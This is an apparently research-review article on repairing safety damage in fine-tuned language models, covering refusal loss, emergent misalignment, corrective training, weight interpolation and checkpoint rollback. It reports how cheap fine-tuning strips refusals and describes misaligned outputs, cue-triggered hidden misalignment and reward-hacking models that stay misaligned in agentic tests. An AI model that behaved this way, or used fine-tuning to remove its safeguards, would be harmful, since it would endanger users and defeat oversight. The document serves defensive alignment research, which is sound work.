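# Repairing fine-tuned language models by editing weights or activations instead of training on corrective data

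## What fine-tuning breaks and how a repair is judged

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering customers' questions about a product or summarising documents in Hindi. It costs far less than building a model from scratch, and both the makers of open models and the companies that sell access to closed ones encourage it. But it can undo part of the safety training that chat models receive before release, which teaches them to refuse dangerous requests and to behave decently in general. This can happen even when the new data contain nothing objectionable. Developers usually respond by training the model again on examples of good behaviour, known as corrective data. A growing number of methods instead change the model's internal numbers directly.

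### Weights, activations and the update

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that are set in training and then stay fixed for every user and prompt. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, the text passes through a stack of layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Methods that intervene on activations mostly change the residual stream, because some behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. Moving a vector along that direction strengthens the behaviour, and moving it the opposite way weakens it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment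 generalization* (2025) describes one such direction in the model GPT-4o, which the researchers named the "misaligned persona".

By the time someone fine-tunes a chat model, it has usually been through two stages already. The pretrained model has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token. Instruction and safety training then turn it into the aligned starting model, the chat model as it stands before the narrow fine-tune. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the weights of that model as θ and the weights after fine-tuning as θ + Δθ. The difference Δθ is the update. Fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that makes the answers in the new dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising

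−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where, for training example i, s is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), u the user's message and a the desired answer. No term in that sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals. They survive only as far as the new data happen to leave them alone.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper and very common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in the paper *LoRA*. A model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns):

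W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 32, B and A together hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the nearly 16.8 million in W₀. When training ends, the developer can add the scaled product to W₀ and ship an ordinary model that runs no slower, or keep it separate and subtract it again later. This is convenient for repair because anyone who has the LoRA matrices already has the update in isolation, whereas after full fine-tuning they need both the original and the fine-tuned weights to work it out.

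### Refusal loss

Refusal loss means that a model complies with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning. An attacker can cause it on purpose. Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents. They also found that users can cause refusal loss unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary data. They trained two models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions. The share that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta. They suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training on data that rewards helpfulness may make it less harmless.

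Training on a narrow, harmless skill also makes models less safe. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, substantially reduced the safety of two models, though by less than training on harmful data did.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the training recipe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They used full fine-tuning, with five passes over the data and a learning rate two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the harmful share at 2.4%, while 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8% and lowered the MMLU score to 65.3. An ordinary developer would probably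 see something closer to the 5,000-example LoRA result, in which the model seems nearly as capable as before but gives many more harmful answers.

Guo and colleagues argue that the damaged model still detects harmful requests and that fine-tuning breaks only the link between detection and refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the aligned model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because so little computation follows the final layer that replacing its activations nearly replaces the answer itself. Stronger evidence is that the internal signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers of the damaged model, but the signal for compliance had grown and overtaken it. If they are right, a repair has to make the refusal signal the stronger of the two again but doesn't have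 to reteach the model what is harmful.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger kind of damage called emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly on unrelated prompts after training on narrowly bad examples. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant gave no warning. After this training, the model misbehaved on prompts that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

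*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance has the same effect as training on the code, only stronger. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because developers are likely to miss subtle errors. Correct advice in the same domains did not produce the effect.

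That last control may not always hold. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. They point out that a model can both generalise badly from the new data and forget its old safety training, and that the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

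### Why a repair for one may miss the other

A repair that works by strengthening refusal can do little about emergent misalignment, in which a model can give harmful answers even to harmless messages. A model should refuse a request for malware, but when a user says they feel bored, it should offer a decent suggestion, and refusing would be a new fault.

A model can lack refusals without being emergently misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query and never refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to much the same degree as the safety-trained version. Safety training can still matter, because under reinforcement learning, where the model learns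 from a score on its own answers, the helpful-only version of another model became clearly more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) located a very small set of weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, and set them to zero. Harmful answers dropped sharply, even under attacks designed to get around refusal. But removing these weights did not protect the model from emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned it on bad advice. Removing a different set of weights, which they had traced to emergent misalignment, did reduce it. They removed the weights before fine-tuning, so the experiment tests prevention and only indirectly tests repair, but it is the most direct sign so far that the two problems have partly separate causes.

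One fine-tune can still produce both emergent misalignment and refusal loss. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on the insecure-code data and found that it answered more of the harmful requests in two standard test sets, which the original model had almost always declined. They call this emergent misalignment, but their test prompts ask for harmful things outright, so in this report's terms it is refusal loss. Researchers use these labels loosely, so a claim that a method "removes emergent misalignment" means little without knowing the test prompts.

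### Three measures

The harmful-response rate measures refusal loss. It is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer from the model, as judged by a second language model. Papers also call it the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate, and they differ on which answers count as harmful. Qi and colleagues count only answers that score 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues count any answer the judge marks unsafe, while Cao and colleagues also require the answer to be coherent. Rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, but the change in rate before and after a repair within one paper is informative.

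The measure of emergent misalignment is the misalignment rate, the share of answers to open-ended, innocent-looking questions that a judge finds misaligned. Betley and colleagues wrote eight such questions, and Dubiński and colleagues sample 100 answers to each, so one percentage point is eight answers out of 800. Wang and colleagues instead use 44 questions and a stricter judge, which looks for malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and they draw a new answer whenever the model produces gibberish. Orgad and colleagues leave out bad answers that repeat the subject of the training data, since a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice has not generalised. The average can also hide large differences between questions, such as the harmlessness scores Zhang and colleagues found, which ran from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

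Both rates have a blind spot, which is that a ruined model can score well on them. Qi and colleagues noticed that more passes over Alpaca did not always raise the harmful-response rate, and thought the likely reason was that an overfitted model had become worse at answering harmful requests along with everything else. There is also a trivial repair that restores the original safety every time: throw the update away and go back to the aligned starting model. Any serious method has to beat that, and the way to see whether it does is to ask how much of the taught skill is left. Retained gain puts a number on it:

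retained gain = (repaired score − starting score) ÷ (fine-tuned score − starting score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 on a task before fine-tuning, 70 after it and 65 after the repair. Fine-tuning added 20 points and 15 remain, so the retained gain is 75%. Discarding the update gives a retained gain of zero, and a negative value means the repair left the model worse at the task than it was before fine-tuning. The ratio is unstable when fine-tuning barely improved the score. If the score had only risen from 50 to 52, a random change of one point would shift the retained gain by 50 percentage points. The retained gain also covers only the fine-tuned task, so a fall in general knowledge, like the one in MMLU above, needs a separate check.

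### Which skills are worth keeping

Retained gain is only worth maximising when the skill is benign, like arithmetic, Hindi or summarising, which a developer wants to keep. In the insecure-code experiment the skill is writing vulnerable code, so a repair that preserved it would also have preserved the harm. Researchers still measure how much of this skill remains. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), for example, uses 100 coding prompts that were not in the training set and a judge that rates the insecurity of each answer from 0 to 100. A high score after an intervention is useful to a scientist because it shows that the narrow habit can persist while the broad misbehaviour goes away. Orgad and colleagues report a result like this. Such a result does not show how much arithmetic would have survived the same treatment.

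Real datasets will often mix good and bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues expect the bad ones that slip in, by accident or through sabotage, to be far outnumbered by good ones. For example, a company that trains a model on its own code archive wants it to learn the house style but not the old security holes. Evaluators then need to track two scores, one for house style, which should go up, and one for security holes, which should go down.

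### Retrain, edit or intervene

A developer who wants to keep the fine-tuned model can train it again on corrective data. A few hundred examples are sometimes enough for it to pass the standard tests, but it may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data (conditional misalignment). The developer can instead edit the weights, for instance by shrinking the fine-tuning update, removing part of it or adding a correction computed from other models. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and use software to modify the activations each time the model runs, typically by adding or removing a component along a chosen direction in the residual stream.

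A developer who trains on corrective data provides examples of good behaviour, and the training process finds the weights that need to change. Editing weights or activations requires someone to know, at least roughly, where in the model the damage is. It also assumes that the damage is in a different place from the skill that fine-tuning taught.

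## Realignment by training on corrective data

Corrective training is fine-tuning again, with better examples. It puts a second update on top of the first:

θ + Δθ + Δθ′

The developer can use the same software or paid service as for the first fine-tune, and stops training when the model's answers look right. But no step removes Δθ, so parts of the first update may remain.

### What the examples contain

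To repair refusal loss, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The training set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse everything. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which safety demonstrations made Llama models safer but also led them to refuse too many harmless requests.

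For emergent misalignment, the corrective examples are mostly ordinary questions with sound answers. They can come from the same domain as the data that caused the misalignment, such as secure code for a model trained on insecure code, or from an unrelated domain. Developers can use in-domain examples only if they know which data caused the problem.

The source of the answers also matters. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the correct answers they used for repair. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless datasets written by people, it became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps. Dubiński and colleagues took users' messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 write new answers, because they expected examples close to the model's own writing to work better. That seems plausible, because a model has less to change when it trains on answers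 it might have given anyway.

### A few dozen training steps

The best-known demonstration is by Wang and colleagues, who call the effect "emergent re-alignment". They started with a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure-code examples and had a misalignment rate of roughly 15%. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, using four examples per step. After 35 steps, the misalignment rate was 0.1% for the secure-code copy, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% for the health-advice copy. The paper reports a total of 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Either total is about 2% of the number of insecure-code examples.

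However, the copy trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the copy trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that in-domain data reverses more of the original fine-tuning, while unrelated data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Secure code is therefore the better choice here, but if the original fine-tuning had taught a benign skill, health advice would look more attractive because it left more of that fine-tuning intact.

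They also tested the copies for more kinds of misbehaviour than the main score covers. Every kind declined, but after 180 steps some were still above the original GPT-4o's level. The training therefore repaired the most malicious behaviour quickly, but the rest more slowly and incompletely.

A much larger set of runs suggests that the choice of domain matters little for the broad misbehaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made 12 narrow datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each dataset had a harmful version and a sound version with the same prompts. For each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, they trained a separate copy on each harmful version, then retrained each damaged copy on each of the 12 sound versions,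 giving 144 combinations per model.

The misalignment spread unevenly. A model trained on harmful tutoring, for instance, misbehaved most on other tutoring requests, whatever the subject. But most of the corrective datasets, whether or not they matched the harmful data, brought the misalignment rate close to zero on 240 varied prompts.

These runs don't show whether a hundred or so examples are enough, because each used 4,100, about 30 times as many as Wang and colleagues needed. The 12 datasets are also more alike than code and health advice are, since Gemini 2.5 Pro generated all of them and every example is a single question and answer. The measure is lenient, because an answer counts as misaligned only if the judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, so a rather bad answer that scores 40 does not count.

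### Using an aligned model as the teacher

Askin and colleagues also repaired models by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from another (the teacher). They gave the damaged student an aligned teacher and tried three arrangements:

- The student learned to reproduce answers that the teacher had written.
- The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers.
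- The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher scored each token by how probable it found it.

All three brought misalignment back close to the level of the original models. An aligned teacher could repair the student even on the same harmful text that had caused the damage. This works because the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to each continuation, and an aligned teacher assigns low probabilities to harmful ones.

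Most developers already have a suitable teacher, the aligned starting model, and could use it to repair a model without collecting a set of good answers. But the starting model lacks the skill that the fine-tune added. If a Hindi summariser learns from it on Hindi documents, it will learn to summarise as badly as the teacher does. It would make sense to choose prompts well away from the taught task, though Wang and colleagues' experience with health advice suggests that such a repair would also leave more of any bad narrow habit in place.

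### Answer length and repeated damage

The speed of these recoveries has raised suspicions that the changes involved are superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky financial advice and on safe advice for the same questions. After the first risky phase, 40 safe examples were enough to cut the misalignment rate sharply. When they trained the repaired model on the risky advice again, it stayed aligned, as if the repair had made it immune.

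The immunity came from the data. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues gave both sets similar lengths, a second risky phase did misalign the repaired model. The paper is less clear about whether length also explains the quick repair. According to the abstract, rapid realignment "largely" disappeared under the length control, but the results section still describes the model realigning soon after the correction, and the paper gives no rates that would show which account is right. Length therefore seems to explain why the repair was permanent and may partly explain why it was quick.

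The experiment tested one model, and the main evidence concerns one subject, although the researchers mention similar trends with medical advice. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to make corrective answers about the same length as the answers they are meant to counteract. It also means that a repaired model has no special protection against the next bad dataset, so developers have to test it again after further fine-tuning.

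Whether a model appears misaligned also depends on the test. Rao and colleagues ran their models on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw little sign of the misalignment that Betley and colleagues' eight innocent-looking questions had revealed. A developer who relied on that benchmark alone would have seen little reason to repair the models.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

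The most serious doubt about corrective training is that it may leave conditional misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o models on insecure code and then, in separate runs, on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The largest run took 2,500 steps, compared with the 35 that Wang and colleagues used.

The repaired models answered the eight standard questions both without a system prompt and with one that told them to fill in a template and format each answer as a Python string. This instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding tasks in the insecure data.

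Without the coding system prompt, the models trained on 10,000 chat examples looked almost perfectly aligned. They also did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Openly misaligned models do much worse on this test. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt.

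The 0.41% rate is very low. The researchers trained three models and took 800 answers from each, so it amounts to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with perhaps one without the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues recount that in the earlier work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% when the prompt suggested coding. If the two coding prompts are roughly comparable, corrective training removed more than 99% of the misalignment.

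The comparison with the untouched model (0.41% against 0%) is also weaker than it looks. If the researchers also took 800 answers from that model, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be nearly 0.4% even though they found none. Their other results are more persuasive. They found the same pattern when they repaired the models with Alpaca data instead of chat data, and when they repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

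One reason to take such a small residue seriously is where it appears. People who fine-tune a model on code will mostly use it for code, so it will receive the kind of prompt that brings out the misalignment every day. The 0.41% applies to open-ended questions in a coding format, not to ordinary programming tasks, but an assistant that handles millions of requests will get many unusual ones.

The misbehaviour is also as broad as before. Dubiński and colleagues report that, with the right cue, it extends to subjects unrelated to the training data. In one of the repaired models, the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. If those two questions accounted for the whole 0.41%, their average rate would be about 1.6%, and a tester who left them out would find no misaligned answers.

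Finally, the residue may be much larger in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with some independence. The damage and the corrective training were both of a different kind, but misalignment again persisted in tests unlike the corrective data.

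Dubiński and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing what the model learns from bad data into a general shift in character, which affects every conversation, and a set of tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt, such as a code template. Both make the bad training answers more probable, so training on those answers strengthens both. Corrective chat examples contain no code templates, so training on them puts strong pressure on the model to reverse the general shift but little pressure to change what it does when a template appears.

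If this account is right, the order of training should affect only how much of the second part survives, and the data are consistent with that. GPT-4o trained on a single mix of chat data and insecure code, with 20% insecure code, gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and almost never without it. Training on the good data after the insecure code left far less misalignment, though the amounts of data also differed.

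It also suggests including the cue in the corrective data, for example by using secure code to repair a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues did this but did not report how the repaired model answered the standard questions under a coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues used the coding prompt, but they repaired their models with general chat and instruction data. Testing a model repaired with secure code under the coding prompt would show whether in-domain examples remove the residue or only narrow the cue that triggers it.

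Even if they do remove it, a developer has to know what the bad data looked like. This is easy with a deliberate insecure-code dataset, but when a few hundred bad examples are scattered through a company's archive, the developer may not know that there is a cue, let alone what it is. Askin and colleagues come close to a general check. They tested their teacher-repaired models on the same kinds of request that had damaged them and found rates of misaligned answers near those of the original models. But one of those originals, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of a set of such prompts, so the test would not have revealed a remaining effect of a fraction of a percentage point.

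Monitoring a model's activations might reveal misalignment that its outputs don't show. Wang and colleagues found that the internal feature they associate with a toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment rate was still zero. They measured this in models trained on a mix of good and bad data, and it is unclear whether the same signal would reveal misalignment that remains after a repair. Monitoring activations on ordinary prompts might also miss misalignment that appears only in response to a cue.

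### How much of the skill survives

The corrective loss, like the original fine-tuning loss, rewards only the answers in its own dataset, so it does nothing to preserve the skill the developer fine-tuned the model for. Adding some of the original task data to the corrective set would preserve the skill, but it could also bring back the damage if that data caused it.

The experiments on emergent misalignment provide little evidence about whether corrective training preserves benign gains from fine-tuning, because the models had no such gains to retain. Dubiński and colleagues report TruthfulQA scores that suggest corrective training did not make the models generally less truthful, but these scores don't measure a newly taught skill.

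Latif and colleagues provide a more relevant figure, though it concerns refusal loss and an unusual form of training. They worked with VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that other developers made by training Qwen2.5-3B heavily on reasoning. It gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful test requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. They wanted to lower VibeThinker-3B's rate without losing its ability to solve mathematics problems.

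They used 30 training prompts, half harmful and half benign. There were no model answers to imitate. Instead, they used evolution strategies, a method that makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores the answers of each copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. Each step used 30 copies. The update rule was

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ĝₜ − αλ(θₜ − θ₀)

where θₜ is the weights at step t, ĝₜ the direction that the scores favour, α the step size and θ₀ the weights of VibeThinker-3B before the repair. The last term pulls the model back towards θ₀, more strongly the further it has moved. It acts as an anchor for the reasoning skill, which is already present in θ₀.

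A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. More helpful answers to benign prompts and safer answers to harmful prompts earned higher rewards. For harmful prompts, the final answer carried three-quarters of the weight and the visible reasoning before it carried one-quarter, because a model can give dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. During training, a system prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests, which made safe answers common enough for training to reinforce them. The researchers removed that prompt for the test, which used 200 harmful requests with eight responses to each.

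| Model | Unsafe responses | Score on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before repair | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies with the anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Evolution strategies without the anchor | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored repair lowered the unsafe rate to about the level of Qwen2.5-3B, and the model answered one fewer of 200 questions correctly. That is a loss of 0.5 percentage points, so if the reasoning training had added 20 points, the model would have kept 97.5% of the gain. The repair without the anchor improved safety less, and its improvement over the unrepaired model could be due to chance. GRPO did worst on mathematics, but it used 1,000 different prompts and a different training budget, so the comparison does not show that evolution strategies are the better method.

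These results are encouraging but quite fragile. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, so another random seed might give a different result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers in both training and testing, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy that judge. The researchers had also checked earlier exploratory versions on the same 200 test requests. Although the reward discouraged refusals of benign prompts, they did not separately test for excessive refusal, the side effect a developer restoring refusals would most expect.

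## Moving the weights back toward the aligned model

Corrective training adds a second update and leaves the first one in place. Weight interpolation shrinks the first update instead. The developer starts from the aligned starting model and adds back only a fraction a of what fine-tuning changed:

θ_repaired = θ + a · Δθ

Setting a = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and a = 0 gives the aligned starting model. Values in between give a weighted average of the two sets of weights, which is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either.

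In a LoRA model, the repaired matrix is

W = W₀ + a · (α/r) · BA

so a simply multiplies the scaling factor that is already in the formula. Lowering an adapter's α from 64 to 32 is the same as setting a = 0.5. (Multiplying both B and A by 0.5 would be a mistake, because it shrinks their product to a quarter.) The change takes seconds, requires no data and is easy to reverse, so the only real expense is testing the model at each setting. The same arithmetic works after full fine-tuning.

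### Harm has to fall faster than skill

Shrinking the fine-tuning update weakens the skill it taught as well as the damage it caused, so interpolation is useful only if the damage fades before the skill does. In the invented example below, the aligned starting model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning raises that to 30%.

| a | Harmful answers, curves separate | Retained gain, curves separate | Harmful answers, curves fall together | Retained gain, curves fall together |
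|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 95% | 21% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 80% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 45% | 10% | 30% |

A developer would probably choose 0.5 or 0.7 where the curves separate. If the curves fall together, interpolation does no better than randomly sending half of all requests to the fine-tuned model and half to the starting model, which would also give 16% harmful answers and half the gain. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses this random choice between two models as the baseline that interpolation has to beat.

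There is some reason to expect the curves to separate. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions by increasing amounts. Refusals held steady up to a certain distance and then collapsed abruptly, while scores on knowledge questions declined gradually. They call this pattern in refusals a "safety basin". When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, each pass over the data moved the weights further from their starting point until the model left the basin. If a fine-tuned model has only just left the basin, moving its weights a short distance back should restore most of its refusals.

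For Qwen2.5-7B, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guaranteed level of safety from the distance between the fine-tuned and starting weights, which interpolation multiplies by *a*. But the guarantee is for an average over copies of the model with random noise in their weights, so it doesn't apply to any single model. The basin also provides little evidence about whether the taught skill survives interpolation. Peng and colleagues measured knowledge the models already had, which is at its best at the starting weights, whereas a new skill is absent there and has to survive the move back.

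### From image classifiers to chat models

The method became well known through work on images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies pictures by matching them to captions, on the photograph collection ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five related collections, which include sketches and sculptures, from 73.4% to 68.6%. With a = 0.5, the combined model outperformed both original models, scoring 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other collections. They named the method WiSE-FT and recommended 0.5 as the default.

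Wortsman and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model can be averaged with its starting point because the two stay in the same region of weight space, where error remains low along the whole straight line between them. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights, by contrast, typically gives a classifier no better than chance.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied the same formula to the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four harmless tasks (reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use), with three random seeds for each. They then tried nine values of a, from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples of the task, without using any safety data to choose it.

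In the medical version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, fell from 30.06% to 0.32%. The table shows results on the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, where harmful answers were harder to reduce. The medical score measures similarity to doctors' real answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The retained gains are calculated from Farn and colleagues' scores.

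| Model and task | Task score: start / fine-tuned / merged | Harmful answers: start / fine-tuned / merged | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 0.524 / 0.571 / 0.574 | 1.2% / 38.9% / 4.1% | 106% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3% / 67.8% / 69.2% | 1.2% / 12.4% / 6.4% | 121% |
| Llama-3-8B, coding | 71.6% / 74.2% / 75.3% | 1.2% / 11.7% / 4.3% | 144% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2% / 65.9% / 67.0% | 9.1% / 17.9% / 12.3% | 102% |
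| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 0.527 / 0.575 / 0.572 | 9.1% / 12.4% / 11.1% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-2B, coding | 52.0% / 52.6% / 53.0% | 0.0% / 5.8% / 3.0% | 161% |

The merged models kept almost all of the skill, and most did slightly better than the fine-tuned ones. (The 161% for Gemma means little, because fine-tuning had added less than one point.) The safety results were more mixed, with merging removing 92% of the added harm in the medical Llama model but only 54% in the reasoning one and 39% in the medical Qwen model. In a few of the other combinations, fine-tuning had done almost no damage to repair.

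Choosing a by task score alone is also risky. Farn and colleagues tuned two more elaborate merging formulas in the same way. Both gave the medical Llama model about the same task score as plain interpolation, but the model gave harmful answers to 23% or 24% of the 330 instructions, compared with 4% under plain interpolation. A developer who has a set of harmful test requests should therefore use it when choosing a, even though the method doesn't require one.

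The experiments covered only harmless training data, models of up to 9 billion weights, and plainly worded harmful requests that used none of the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. Using one value of a for the whole model is also rather coarse. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers with those of a separately trained safe model, and other methods reset only selected weights.

### Emergent misalignment fades before the narrow habit

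Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested something close to interpolation on emergent misalignment. They took LoRA updates that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical or risky financial advice. They replaced varying amounts of each harmful update with an unrelated, harmless LoRA update of the same size, then compared how much broad misalignment and how much narrow misbehaviour on the training subject remained.

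As the fine-tuning update was reduced, broad misalignment fell faster than narrow misalignment. With 60% of the medical update left in Qwen, the model kept 10% of its original broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow misalignment. Across four models and seven settings, the difference was statistically clear in 22 of 28 cases and never reversed. A control that only scaled the update down, without mixing in another, showed the same tendency.

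This order is encouraging for a developer who wants to preserve a harmless skill, since it suggests that what the model learned directly is more robust than the side effects. It doesn't show that a useful skill would survive, because the narrow behaviour here was itself harmful and also faded faster than the update shrank. The second update may have disturbed the model in ways that scaling alone would not.

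The same order can mislead a developer whose data were bad. A test with general questions may find nothing while the model still gives dangerous medical advice, which is why Zhou and Rodolà warn that a merged model looks safer than it is. Their narrow test set the standard eight questions in a hospital or a bank, so that a user who feels bored becomes a user who feels bored while waiting in a bank. Misalignment that lasts longest under those conditions closely resembles the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after corrective training. The remedy is to test with prompts from the training domain and keep lowering a until the model answers those safely as well. In Zhou and Rodolà's comparison of merging formulas, an equal mix brought both general and narrow misbehaviour close to zero.

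Interpolation also depends on having an aligned model to move toward. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial models with each other, 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment remained at every setting. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model and later wants to move back toward it has to know that the original was aligned.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the damage appears late, they can return to a checkpoint saved before it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this often works for emergent misalignment.

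They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They trained the open models using LoRA with rank 32, making one pass over 5,400 examples. They repeated this with two random seeds and saved about eight checkpoints per run. They tested each checkpoint with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and a second model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They also trained a copy of every model on secure code and counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than that copy.

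By this standard, only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one, for a total of seven misaligned runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint in each of these runs without significant misalignment, and by then the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% with one seed and 100% with the other after only 8 of about 40 steps.

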